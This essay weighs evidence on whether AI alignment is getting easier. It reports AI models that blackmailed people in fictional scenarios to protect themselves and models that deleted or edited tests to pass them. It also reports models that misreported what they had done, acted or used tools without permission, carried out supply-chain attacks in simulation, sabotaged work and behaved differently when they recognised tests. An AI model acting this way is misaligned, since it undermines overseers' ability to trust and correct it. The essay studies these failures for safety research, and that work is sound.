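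Greater uncertainty can raise a risk estimate even if the most likely value stays the same. Suppose Anthropic had been 99% sure that the risk was 0.1% and had given a 1% chance that it was 2%. The average is about 0.12%. If the incidents moved those odds to 90% and 10%, the average rises to 0.29%, although 0.1% is still the most likely value. Anthropic attaches no public numbers to its ratings, so outsiders can't tell how large the real change was. The ratings are close enough that the summary for Fable 5 first gave the risk as "low", which Anthropic (2026) corrected to "very low" to match the rest of the document.

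Audit scores improved over this period while the risk rating got worse. This can happen because a more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves, and people trust it with more important work. Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Opus 4.8* that alignment techniques are improving but capabilities are improving faster, so the risk rises, and that the absence of a disaster so far is only modest evidence against this. Anthropic gives a small example of the same effect. When a safety filter flags a conversation with Opus 5, the older Opus 4.8 takes over. This combination scores slightly worse than Opus 5 alone on some alignment measures, but Anthropic still thinks it is safer because Opus 4.8 is less capable.

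So F stays small only if the rate of bad behaviour falls fast enough to offset the greater harm each failure could do.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Other evidence against easy generalisation comes from experiments on fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Betley and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), found that fine-tuning on a narrow task could make a model misbehave in response to unrelated prompts. For example, a model trained to give bad advice about car repairs might also give harmful answers about money and politics. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), report that researchers have since produced the effect with a wide range of datasets, model families and training setups.

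Researchers usually measure emergent misalignment by asking the fine-tuned model a small set of questions and having a second model rate each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and, separately, for coherence. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses the standard thresholds, which count an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and, to exclude gibberish, above 50 for coherence.

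With a fixed cutoff, a small change in scoring can greatly change the misalignment rate. If a fifth of a model's answers score between 26 and 29 for alignment, a judge that rates every answer five points higher would cut the rate by twenty percentage points. Domingues and colleagues say that published rates are sensitive to the questions, the judge and the thresholds, and can reflect a loss of ability rather than misalignment. They tracked eight kinds of bad behaviour separately across eight models and 13 fine-tuning datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates often misbehaved in very different ways.

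The effect may also be shallower than it first seemed. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced it, and at first a few good examples seemed to remove it almost at once. Most of that recovery came from a difference in the length of the answers. Once the researchers matched the lengths, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. The study concludes that some of the effect may reflect quirks of the data and the tests rather than a lasting change inside the model.

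Optimists can take some comfort from that, since a shallow fault should be easier to remove. But if a few examples can push a model back and forth, its good behaviour may be shallow too. Leike himself says in a footnote that it would be pretty easy to make an evil version of Claude that was just as smart. The experiments don't show what happens as capability grows. Testing that would mean training several generations of one model family on the same thirteen datasets and checking whether the stronger models were harder to corrupt.

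In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that reward hacking, a more natural cause than fine-tuning on bad examples, could lead to much wider misbehaviour. Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* calls the result "egregious misalignment" and says it arose in the kind of environment that Anthropic uses to train its products. The researchers had told the models about ways to cheat and had picked training environments where cheating was possible, but they hadn't trained the models in the wider misbehaviour, which followed once the models learned to cheat.

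This is more troubling than the fine-tuning result because models also find ways to cheat on their own, so leaving out bad examples isn't enough to prevent the problem. Anthropic still saw Opus 5 edit or delete tests to pass them in some training sessions. But Opus 5 had the best audit scores, so a little cheating evidently doesn't ruin a model, at least with the precautions Anthropic now takes. The misalignment in the November study was also easy to see, which gave the researchers something to correct.

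Training can spread good traits in the same way. Hubinger recounts an experiment in which researchers gave a model invented documents about an AI that tries to please the system that scores it. They then trained the model to show some of the traits in the documents, and it picked up the others without being trained to show them. He hopes to do the same with good traits. Developers would teach a model what a well-aligned AI is like and train it on the traits that are easy to check, and perhaps it would pick up the rest.

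Surprising generalisation by itself is only modest evidence that alignment is hard. It becomes stronger evidence if researchers keep failing to predict how models will generalise, because developers then have to find out by testing, and some situations are too dangerous to test.

### A more capable model that behaved worse

The clearest setback for the trend came from OpenAI, which had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but decided against it after internal tests, according to a Reuters report on CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The model deceived people more than its predecessor did and didn't always accurately disclose what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission and occasionally tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe, a problem OpenAI calls "scope authorization".

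Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the original report didn't name the evaluations, and without the scores it is hard to tell whether the decline was small or large.

The regression seems to have come with an improvement. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was better at avoiding "laziness", OpenAI's word for stopping before a task is finished. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain as saying there was a trade-off in anything to do with safety and alignment. This could happen because a model rewarded for getting past obstacles may come to treat a missing permission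 as another obstacle.

Claude's record suggests that the trade-off isn't strict. Compared with Opus 4.8, Opus 5 refused fewer reasonable requests and also took fewer reckless actions. But Opus 5 ignored explicit constraints slightly more often than Mythos 5 did. Models from both companies have trouble when finishing a job conflicts with staying within its limits, and customers will keep asking for models that finish the job.

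The setback may be part of a longer trend. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release, and found it more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulation. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that the victim gets from somebody else. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that, with OpenAI's safety filters off, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

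Part of that increase may come from greater skill. If both models attempted the attack in 30% of runs, and the older one succeeded in 21% of its attempts while the newer one succeeded in 97%, the completion rates would be 6.3% and 29.1% with no change in the models' willingness to attack. Counting attempts as well as successes would separate the effect of skill from that of willingness, though the harm to potential victims depends on completed attacks.

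How much the shelved release should change anyone's view depends on how often regressions would happen even if alignment were easy. If alignment is easy, perhaps one major release in ten is worse than its predecessor, which gives about a 65% chance of at least one regression in ten releases. If alignment is hard and the rate is three in ten, the chance is about 97%. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that alignment is hard should move to about 60% after seeing one. Two or three regressions in a row at the same company would be much stronger evidence. OpenAI said it would investigate the cause. Results for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra on the same two evaluations would show whether GPT-6.1 was an isolated regression.

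OpenAI did catch the problem before the public had access to the model. Its response is evidence that testing works and that a company will sometimes act on the results, even though the model is evidence against alignment methods generalising smoothly.

### The step that nobody has tested

All alignment results so far come from models that couldn't have overpowered their overseers. Yudkowsky and Soares think this makes the results nearly worthless as a guide to models that could. Supporters of ordinary methods can reply that a pessimist could have made a similar objection before each earlier advance. For example, nobody had aligned a model that could work alone for hours until developers built one.

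The reply is right about some kinds of danger and wrong about others, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that alignment is easy, a 25% chance that it is gradually hard, and a 25% chance that it has a hidden difficulty that appears only when a model could win. If it is gradually hard, each step up in capability has a 20% chance of producing a serious, visible failure of the methods. After eight steps without such a failure, the chance that alignment is gradually hard falls to about 5%. The chance that it is easy rises to 63%, but the chance of a hidden difficulty also rises, to 32%, because eight clean steps were equally likely in both cases. The total chance that alignment is hard falls from 50% to 37%, and further clean steps could never push it below a third.

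Someone who starts with only a 5% probability on the hidden difficulty will end up with a much lower total, so the argument depends on how plausible that difficulty was to begin with. Past steps can provide indirect evidence about this. When people predicted that trouble would start at a particular step and it went well, their judgement about the next such step deserves less trust. Leike had worried about the growth of reinforcement learning, so the improvement that followed should count for more than several steps that nobody had worried about. There is no such evidence yet from training on long real-world tasks, the step that worries Hubinger most.

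Researchers can study parts of the untested step separately. A model with bad goals would act on its estimate of whether it could get away with something, so researchers can create situations where it apparently could. Anthropic attempted this with 163 scenarios from real work sessions, and its monitoring of Opus 5 found no long-term strategic deception or evasion of oversight. Such tests are less informative if the model suspects a test, and they offer it much less than control of the world. A model that resisted small temptations might still give in to a large one, but giving in to a small one would quickly show that it was misaligned.

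A model might also do lasting damage without overpowering anybody. Hubinger wants developers to make it as hard as possible for a misaligned model to sabotage alignment research. If a model helped train its successor and secretly passed on its own bad goals, the critical failure could come well before any model could beat its overseers in an open conflict. This kind of sabotage is easier to study than a takeover, which nobody can rehearse, because people can give a model research tasks with known answers or have several unrelated models check the same work.

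The reply weakens the objection but doesn't refute it. The objection still justifies assigning a substantial probability to failure that good behaviour alone can't rule out, though it gives no reason to ignore evidence about gradual failures.

### Results that would separate easy from hard

A useful result is one that would be much more likely if alignment is easy than if it is hard. The probabilities in this table are rough guesses. The last two columns show the updated probability that alignment is hard, starting from 50%, if the result is observed and if it is not.

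| Result | Chance if easy | Chance if hard | "Hard" after the result | "Hard" after the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The next release scores better on its developer's own audit | 90% | 75% | 45% | 71% |
| With the alignment training held fixed, bad behaviour stays flat through a tenfold increase in computing power | 60% | 15% | 20% | 68% |
| Researchers predict from the training alone how a new model will act in untried situations, and are mostly right | 50% | 15% | 23% | 63% |
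| Models trained on long real-world tasks pass up chances to gain power that look genuine to them | 80% | 30% | 27% | 78% |
| Outsiders with access to company logs find that serious incidents per task fall for two years | 60% | 20% | 25% | 67% |

Developers publish the result in the first row most often, but it changes the estimate least, because companies train hard for good audit scores in either case. The prediction test comes from Hubinger, who wants a science of generalisation that could let developers predict what a training method will produce. The log test requires access that outsiders mostly lack. Anthropic's own search missed one of its four break-ins, and Australia learned of the Medicare breach only because OpenAI sent an email.

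Companies could run the test with fixed alignment training now, on models they never intend to release. Anthropic could take the alignment data and procedures it used for Opus 4.5 in November 2025, apply them unchanged to the base model behind one of its latest releases, and run the resulting model and Opus 4.5 through the same audit. This would require one extra round of post-training but no new pretraining run. If the new model behaved about as well as Opus 4.5, the old methods would have kept working across a large jump in capability without updates. If it cheated and lied like the models of early 2025, the improvement since then would be due much more to constant fixes.

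## What cheap fixes for observed misbehaviour show

Even if recent models behave well mainly because developers keep fixing them, the fixes could still be good news. If developers can fix each fault soon after noticing it, most of the work can wait until faults appear. In the earlier formula, that lowers S (the share of harm that only early work can avert) and perhaps F (the chance that ordinary methods fail). Barnett and colleagues rely on this argument when they credit the improvement in OpenAI's models to years of patching.

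A repair supports waiting only if four things are true of it:

- People noticed the fault in time to act.
- The fix removed the cause of the fault, and not only the symptom that somebody was measuring.
- The fix lasts through further training and in later models.
- The fault did no lasting harm before the fix arrived.

If each of the four conditions had an independent 80% chance of holding for the next serious fault, the chance of all four holding would be only about 41%. Published repairs vary widely in how well they meet these conditions.

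### A flattering update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout finished on Friday the 25th, and by Sunday the company had noticed that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night as a stopgap, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

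OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes, each of which had looked helpful on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. One of the changes rewarded the model for thumbs-up ratings from users, who sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one.

Restoring the old version was so quick because it worked whether or not this explanation was right. But a rollback needs an earlier version without the fault, and it couldn't help with a fault that people discover only after they have come to depend on the new model's abilities.

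OpenAI did not catch the fault before release, though it was easy to see once the public had the model. Results on the standard tests looked good, and the release process had no test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because users in a small trial liked it. That trial relied on user approval, the same kind of signal that had helped cause the fault.

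OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. If the update led one in 100,000 of them into a serious mistake, it harmed 5,000 people. That harm couldn't spread by itself, and it stopped growing when OpenAI restored the old model. A fault in an agent that can break into computers might do far more harm in five days, since the attack on Hugging Face in 2026 took only three.

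OpenAI also added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or a bad personality, even if the only evidence is a tester's impression. These changes support the argument from iteration better than the rollback does, because they could catch the next fault before it reaches the public.

### Asking for the fault during training

Inoculation prompting is a simple fix for a harder problem. Developers sometimes reward cheating by accident because their tests of success have loopholes, and Anthropic's reward-hacking study found that a model that learns to cheat can start to misbehave in other ways. With inoculation prompting, the training instructions ask for the cheating, so the model is following instructions when it cheats and has less reason to learn that it is the sort of AI that cheats. Developers leave the request out when people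 use the model.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tried this on small models in four settings. The training data in each taught a useful skill together with a fault:

- code that passed the visible test and failed on anything else
- restaurant ratings that followed a misleading pattern
- maths answers that always agreed with the user
- persuasive but abusive replies from Reddit

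The method reduced the fault in all four settings with little loss of skill. In the coding experiment, where every training example was a cheat, two of the four added instructions left the model better at the task than it had been before training. Instructions that produced the most misbehaviour before training usually gave the best protection afterwards, which gives researchers a way to choose them. But small changes in wording could matter a great deal. In the maths experiment, telling the model to "respond" as if the user's solution were correct worked much worse than telling it to "behave" that way.

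Small models trained by reinforcement learning in *Countdown-Code* (2026) showed a similar split. They cheated almost every time while the instructions described the loophole, and almost never once the description was removed. But *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites work in which this method only partly prevented reward hacking in reinforcement learning. It also notes that Anthropic has reported using the method on two of its models, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

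Inoculation, which adds an instruction during training, takes little effort, but it may tie the fault to certain cues instead of removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that can lead it to adopt Hitler's identity. Without inoculation, the models gave Hitler as their name 31% of the time when a question used the same format as the training data. Nine of ten inoculated models rarely or never did so. When the researchers put the training instruction back, the models claimed to be Hitler in nearly all their answers. In some models, similarly worded instructions also brought the persona back, even one that meant the opposite.

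Two more familiar fixes had the same weakness. One was to mix good training data with the bad. GPT-4o fine-tuned on a mixture containing 20% insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 22% of its answers were misaligned when it had to format them like code. The other was to train on good data afterwards. After 10,000 good examples, a model that had learned from insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. It gave them about ten times as often when it had to format its answers like code, but still only 0.41% of the time, so this fix removed most of the problem and hid some of it.

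Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, measured a larger gap. Across five inoculated versions of a small model, the average rate of misaligned answers was 1.2% with no special instruction and 48.1% with the instruction used in training. That instruction told the model to be malicious and evil, so some of the increase may come from the models simply obeying it. The results from Dubiński and colleagues are harder to explain that way, because telling their inoculated models to be truthful or honest also brought out misbehaviour, while the same words did not do so in models without the bad training.

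*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested a variant that marks the bad behaviour with an invented word. Misalignment on unfamiliar questions still rose from 0.17 to 0.37 when the prompt mentioned a "quarantine", and to 0.33 when it mentioned a simulation. People can use words like these without malicious intent.

These experiments may be harsher than commercial training, in which models mostly learn from their own answers. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on its own answers, the training instruction led to misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, against 21.6% when the training answers came from another model, and harmless variations led to none. Qwen3-32B didn't benefit in the same way. Inoculation prompting is therefore worth using, but a clean result on standard questions is poor evidence that the fault has gone.

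### Claude and the blackmail tests

In 2025 Anthropic put models in fictional situations where they could protect themselves or their goals by doing something unethical. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account of how it fixed this behaviour, says that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time, and that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the test. Taken alone, these results would suggest a complete repair.

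*Teaching Claude Why*, the longer account by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), is more useful because it compares several fixes. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured its average rate of misbehaviour in tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour in the tests |
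|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of an AI that resists similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the AI explaining its ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas themselves | 3 million | About 1% |

The last two rows look equally good, but the model that had learned to give advice did best on a broader audit, even though its training contained nothing like the tests. Training on close copies of the tests reduced misbehaviour on those tests but not in the held-out audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect while leaving most of it in place.

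This changes how to read a result in Leike's *Alignment is not solved*, where the misbehaviour falls to essentially zero with Sonnet 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues say that Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were the only released models that Anthropic trained on copies of the tests. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models, which had the broader training. A perfect score after training on copies of the tests therefore reflects a rather different fix from a perfect score after the broader training.

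The researchers concluded that Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations, so a model working alone with tools fell back on what it had learned from text, including science fiction about bad AI. When they gave the AI in one scenario a name other than Claude, it misbehaved more. Training on documents about Claude's intended character and stories about admirable AIs cut blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment, though the stories weren't about blackmail. A fix aimed at a tested cause is better evidence than a patch, even though the researchers say they don't fully understand why it works.

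It is less clear that the fix lasts by itself. The improvement persisted through further reinforcement learning, but the researchers used tasks that reward harmlessness, which would tend to reinforce it. Training that rewards a model for getting a job done by any means would be a harder test. The perfect scores of later models also don't show that one fix lasted, because Anthropic applied the new methods again to every model from Opus 4.5 onwards.

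The blackmail did no harm because it happened only in fictional scenarios, which researchers had built before any real agent had the chance to do it. Early work met the first condition (someone went looking), and the repair drew on a training method that Anthropic had developed for earlier safety research. The repair wasn't especially quick, either. Six months passed between the releases of Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, and at the recent pace, the length of task that models can complete nearly triples in that time.

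New faults have appeared alongside the old one. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, searched models from six developers for misbehaviour and found agents that secretly changed work they objected to, helped users conceal fraud, mislabelled records and coached people to disclose confidential information. In one scenario Opus 4.5, which had a perfect score on the blackmail test, interfered with a project without permission in 8 of 20 runs, although it told the team each time. Because the researchers were looking for failures, the figure doesn't estimate how often this happens in ordinary use, but it does show that a perfect score on one test doesn't guarantee good behaviour on others.

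### Ten faults and a team of AI researchers

If AI systems could do the repairs, lead times might shrink much further. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten known faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and hiding uncertainty.

Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, received scores on three to five tests and tried again. It couldn't copy answers from a stronger model, and a method failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, so the agents' share of the bill was under $1,000 per fault.

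For all ten faults, the leading method beat the original model on a test the agents had never seen. Most of the gains also appeared in open-ended audits and in models up to 4.7 times larger. On the seven faults for which human researchers had submitted ideas, the agents overtook the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. The 28 researchers had up to eight hours each but no chance to revise their ideas, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest.

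The agents' methods mitigated sycophancy but did not eliminate it. In two comparisons, agents with the full set-up closed 23% and 29% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score. Agents that worked towards only one test produced methods that didn't generalise, which matches Anthropic's experience with copies of the blackmail scenarios.

Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 repair an early, partly trained version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 raised the model's alignment score to 65% in about 60 hours, using some 2,400 training examples. The version that Anthropic released scored 72%. This is an encouraging test of Garriga-Alonso's proposal that each model help align the next. But the two models were only two points apart on Epoch's index, which is about seven weeks of progress at the recent rate.

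Chen and colleagues chose faults that people already knew how to measure, so they assumed the first condition. They acknowledge that an agent has nothing to work towards when a fault has no test, and that they didn't check whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Speed also limits the approach. The best method for a fault came from roughly 150 attempts, which is feasible at half an hour each. If a fault appeared only after two days of continuous work, 150 attempts would take five agents two months, even with no thinking time between them.

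Agents also cheated on 39 of the 1,601 methods in the study. Most of those agents resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, and none of the methods that the study reports came from cheating. Honest error is a subtler danger. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that AI-run research could look convincing while containing systematic mistakes that neither people nor agents notice. Fixed tests limit that danger for known faults, but they can't show whether they measure the right thing.

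### Models that recognise a test

A repair can also appear to work only because the model recognises the test. Evaluation awareness is a model's sensitivity to signs that it is being tested. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) stresses that the term describes behaviour and does not imply consciousness. The paper raises the concern that developers could release models that are safe only while they are being observed.

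Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of the situations it thinks are real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 10% of tests, its measured misbehaviour rate is 18%. Now suppose extra training teaches it to recognise 90% of tests but doesn't change how it behaves in real situations. The measured rate falls to 2%, so the training appears to have cut misbehaviour ninefold.

This problem is especially serious for covert behaviour, in which a model hides what it is doing from the people it works for. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, studied training against such behaviour. Lynch and colleagues cite the study to support their warning that a model may act differently once it recognises an evaluation. Training a model not to hide things may also teach it to recognise tests for hiding things. A fall in covert behaviour after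 such training could therefore come from better conduct, better recognition of tests, or both, and the test score alone isn't enough to tell which.

Recognising a test doesn't always make models behave better. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* suggests that some apparent scheming may be an attempt to please researchers who seem to expect it. In 12 of 20 runs of a scenario that Lynch and colleagues tested, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in an evaluation. It secretly sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. The difference is too small to mean much, and a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

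Leike has some evidence that Claude's progress isn't mainly explained by its recognising tests. Anthropic found a set of training data that made Opus 4.5 much more aware of tests and removed it. The final model was much less aware of tests and also much less misaligned. If Claude had been behaving well mostly because it spotted the tests, removing the data should have made its scores worse. Leike's best guess is that evaluation awareness has a minor effect compared with the real improvement, though he says he can't speak for other companies' models. Anthropic may also have improved other parts of the training in the meantime, which would make it harder to tell what effect removing the data had.

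Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 finished pretraining before Anthropic published its blackmail scenarios, so their pretraining data couldn't have included descriptions of them. Later models could have been trained on such descriptions, so their perfect scores on these well-known scenarios are weaker evidence of alignment than the same scores on a new test.

### Telling a removed fault from a hidden one

ChatGPT's flattery was easy to notice because it appeared in ordinary conversations. People complained, and anyone could check whether it had stopped. Deception and misbehaviour triggered by a cue are harder to check, because a test can come back clean whether the fault has been repaired or has only become harder to find. Easy fixes are therefore good evidence for delaying preparation for faults like flattery, but weak evidence for delaying it for deception or cue-triggered misbehaviour.

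Suppose visible and hidden faults each account for half of the expected harm, and quick repair can prevent 90% of the harm from visible ones. Total expected harm then falls by 45%. But hidden faults account for about 91% of what remains, so most of the early work that is still worthwhile would go into detecting them.

A follow-up test could show which kind of repair a developer has made by comparing the repaired model with a control model from the same starting point that never had the flawed training. A separate team would test both on ordinary tasks, on new temptations unlike those in the repair, and on prompts that resemble the flawed training without asking for anything bad. The developer would then train both models further on unrelated work, including tasks that reward misbehaviour, and the team would repeat the tests. If the fault has gone, the repaired model should never behave worse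 than the control.

Choosing test prompts is hard because a prompt's wording is a poor guide to whether it will revive the fault. Kwon and colleagues recorded the model's internal activity just before it answered and compared it with its activity during the inoculated training. For misalignment, this similarity correlated with how strongly a prompt revived the fault, with rank correlations of 0.89 in the smaller of two models and 0.77 in the larger. The correlations for similarity between the texts were 0.67 and 0.51. In a second experiment, in which the fault was writing in capital letters, similarity between the texts was no help. The evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours in one family of models, but the method could help testers find risky prompts before users do.

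The test would also need many runs. If a model misbehaves in none of 20 runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 15%, using the usual rule of dividing three by the number of clean runs. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs, which is practical only if each run is short.

Passing the follow-up test could be much stronger evidence of a real repair than passing a developer's standard test. Suppose someone thinks a repair is equally likely to have removed a fault or hidden it. If the standard test comes out clean 95% of the time when the fault is gone and 90% of the time when it is hidden, passing it raises their belief in a real repair only from 50% to 51%. If the follow-up test comes out clean 90% of the time in the first case and 15% in the second, passing it raises that belief to 86%, and failing it lowers it to about 11%. Outsiders can't easily run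 the follow-up test, because they don't know what was in the training data or have the control model, so developers would have to run it themselves or give independent testers access to both.
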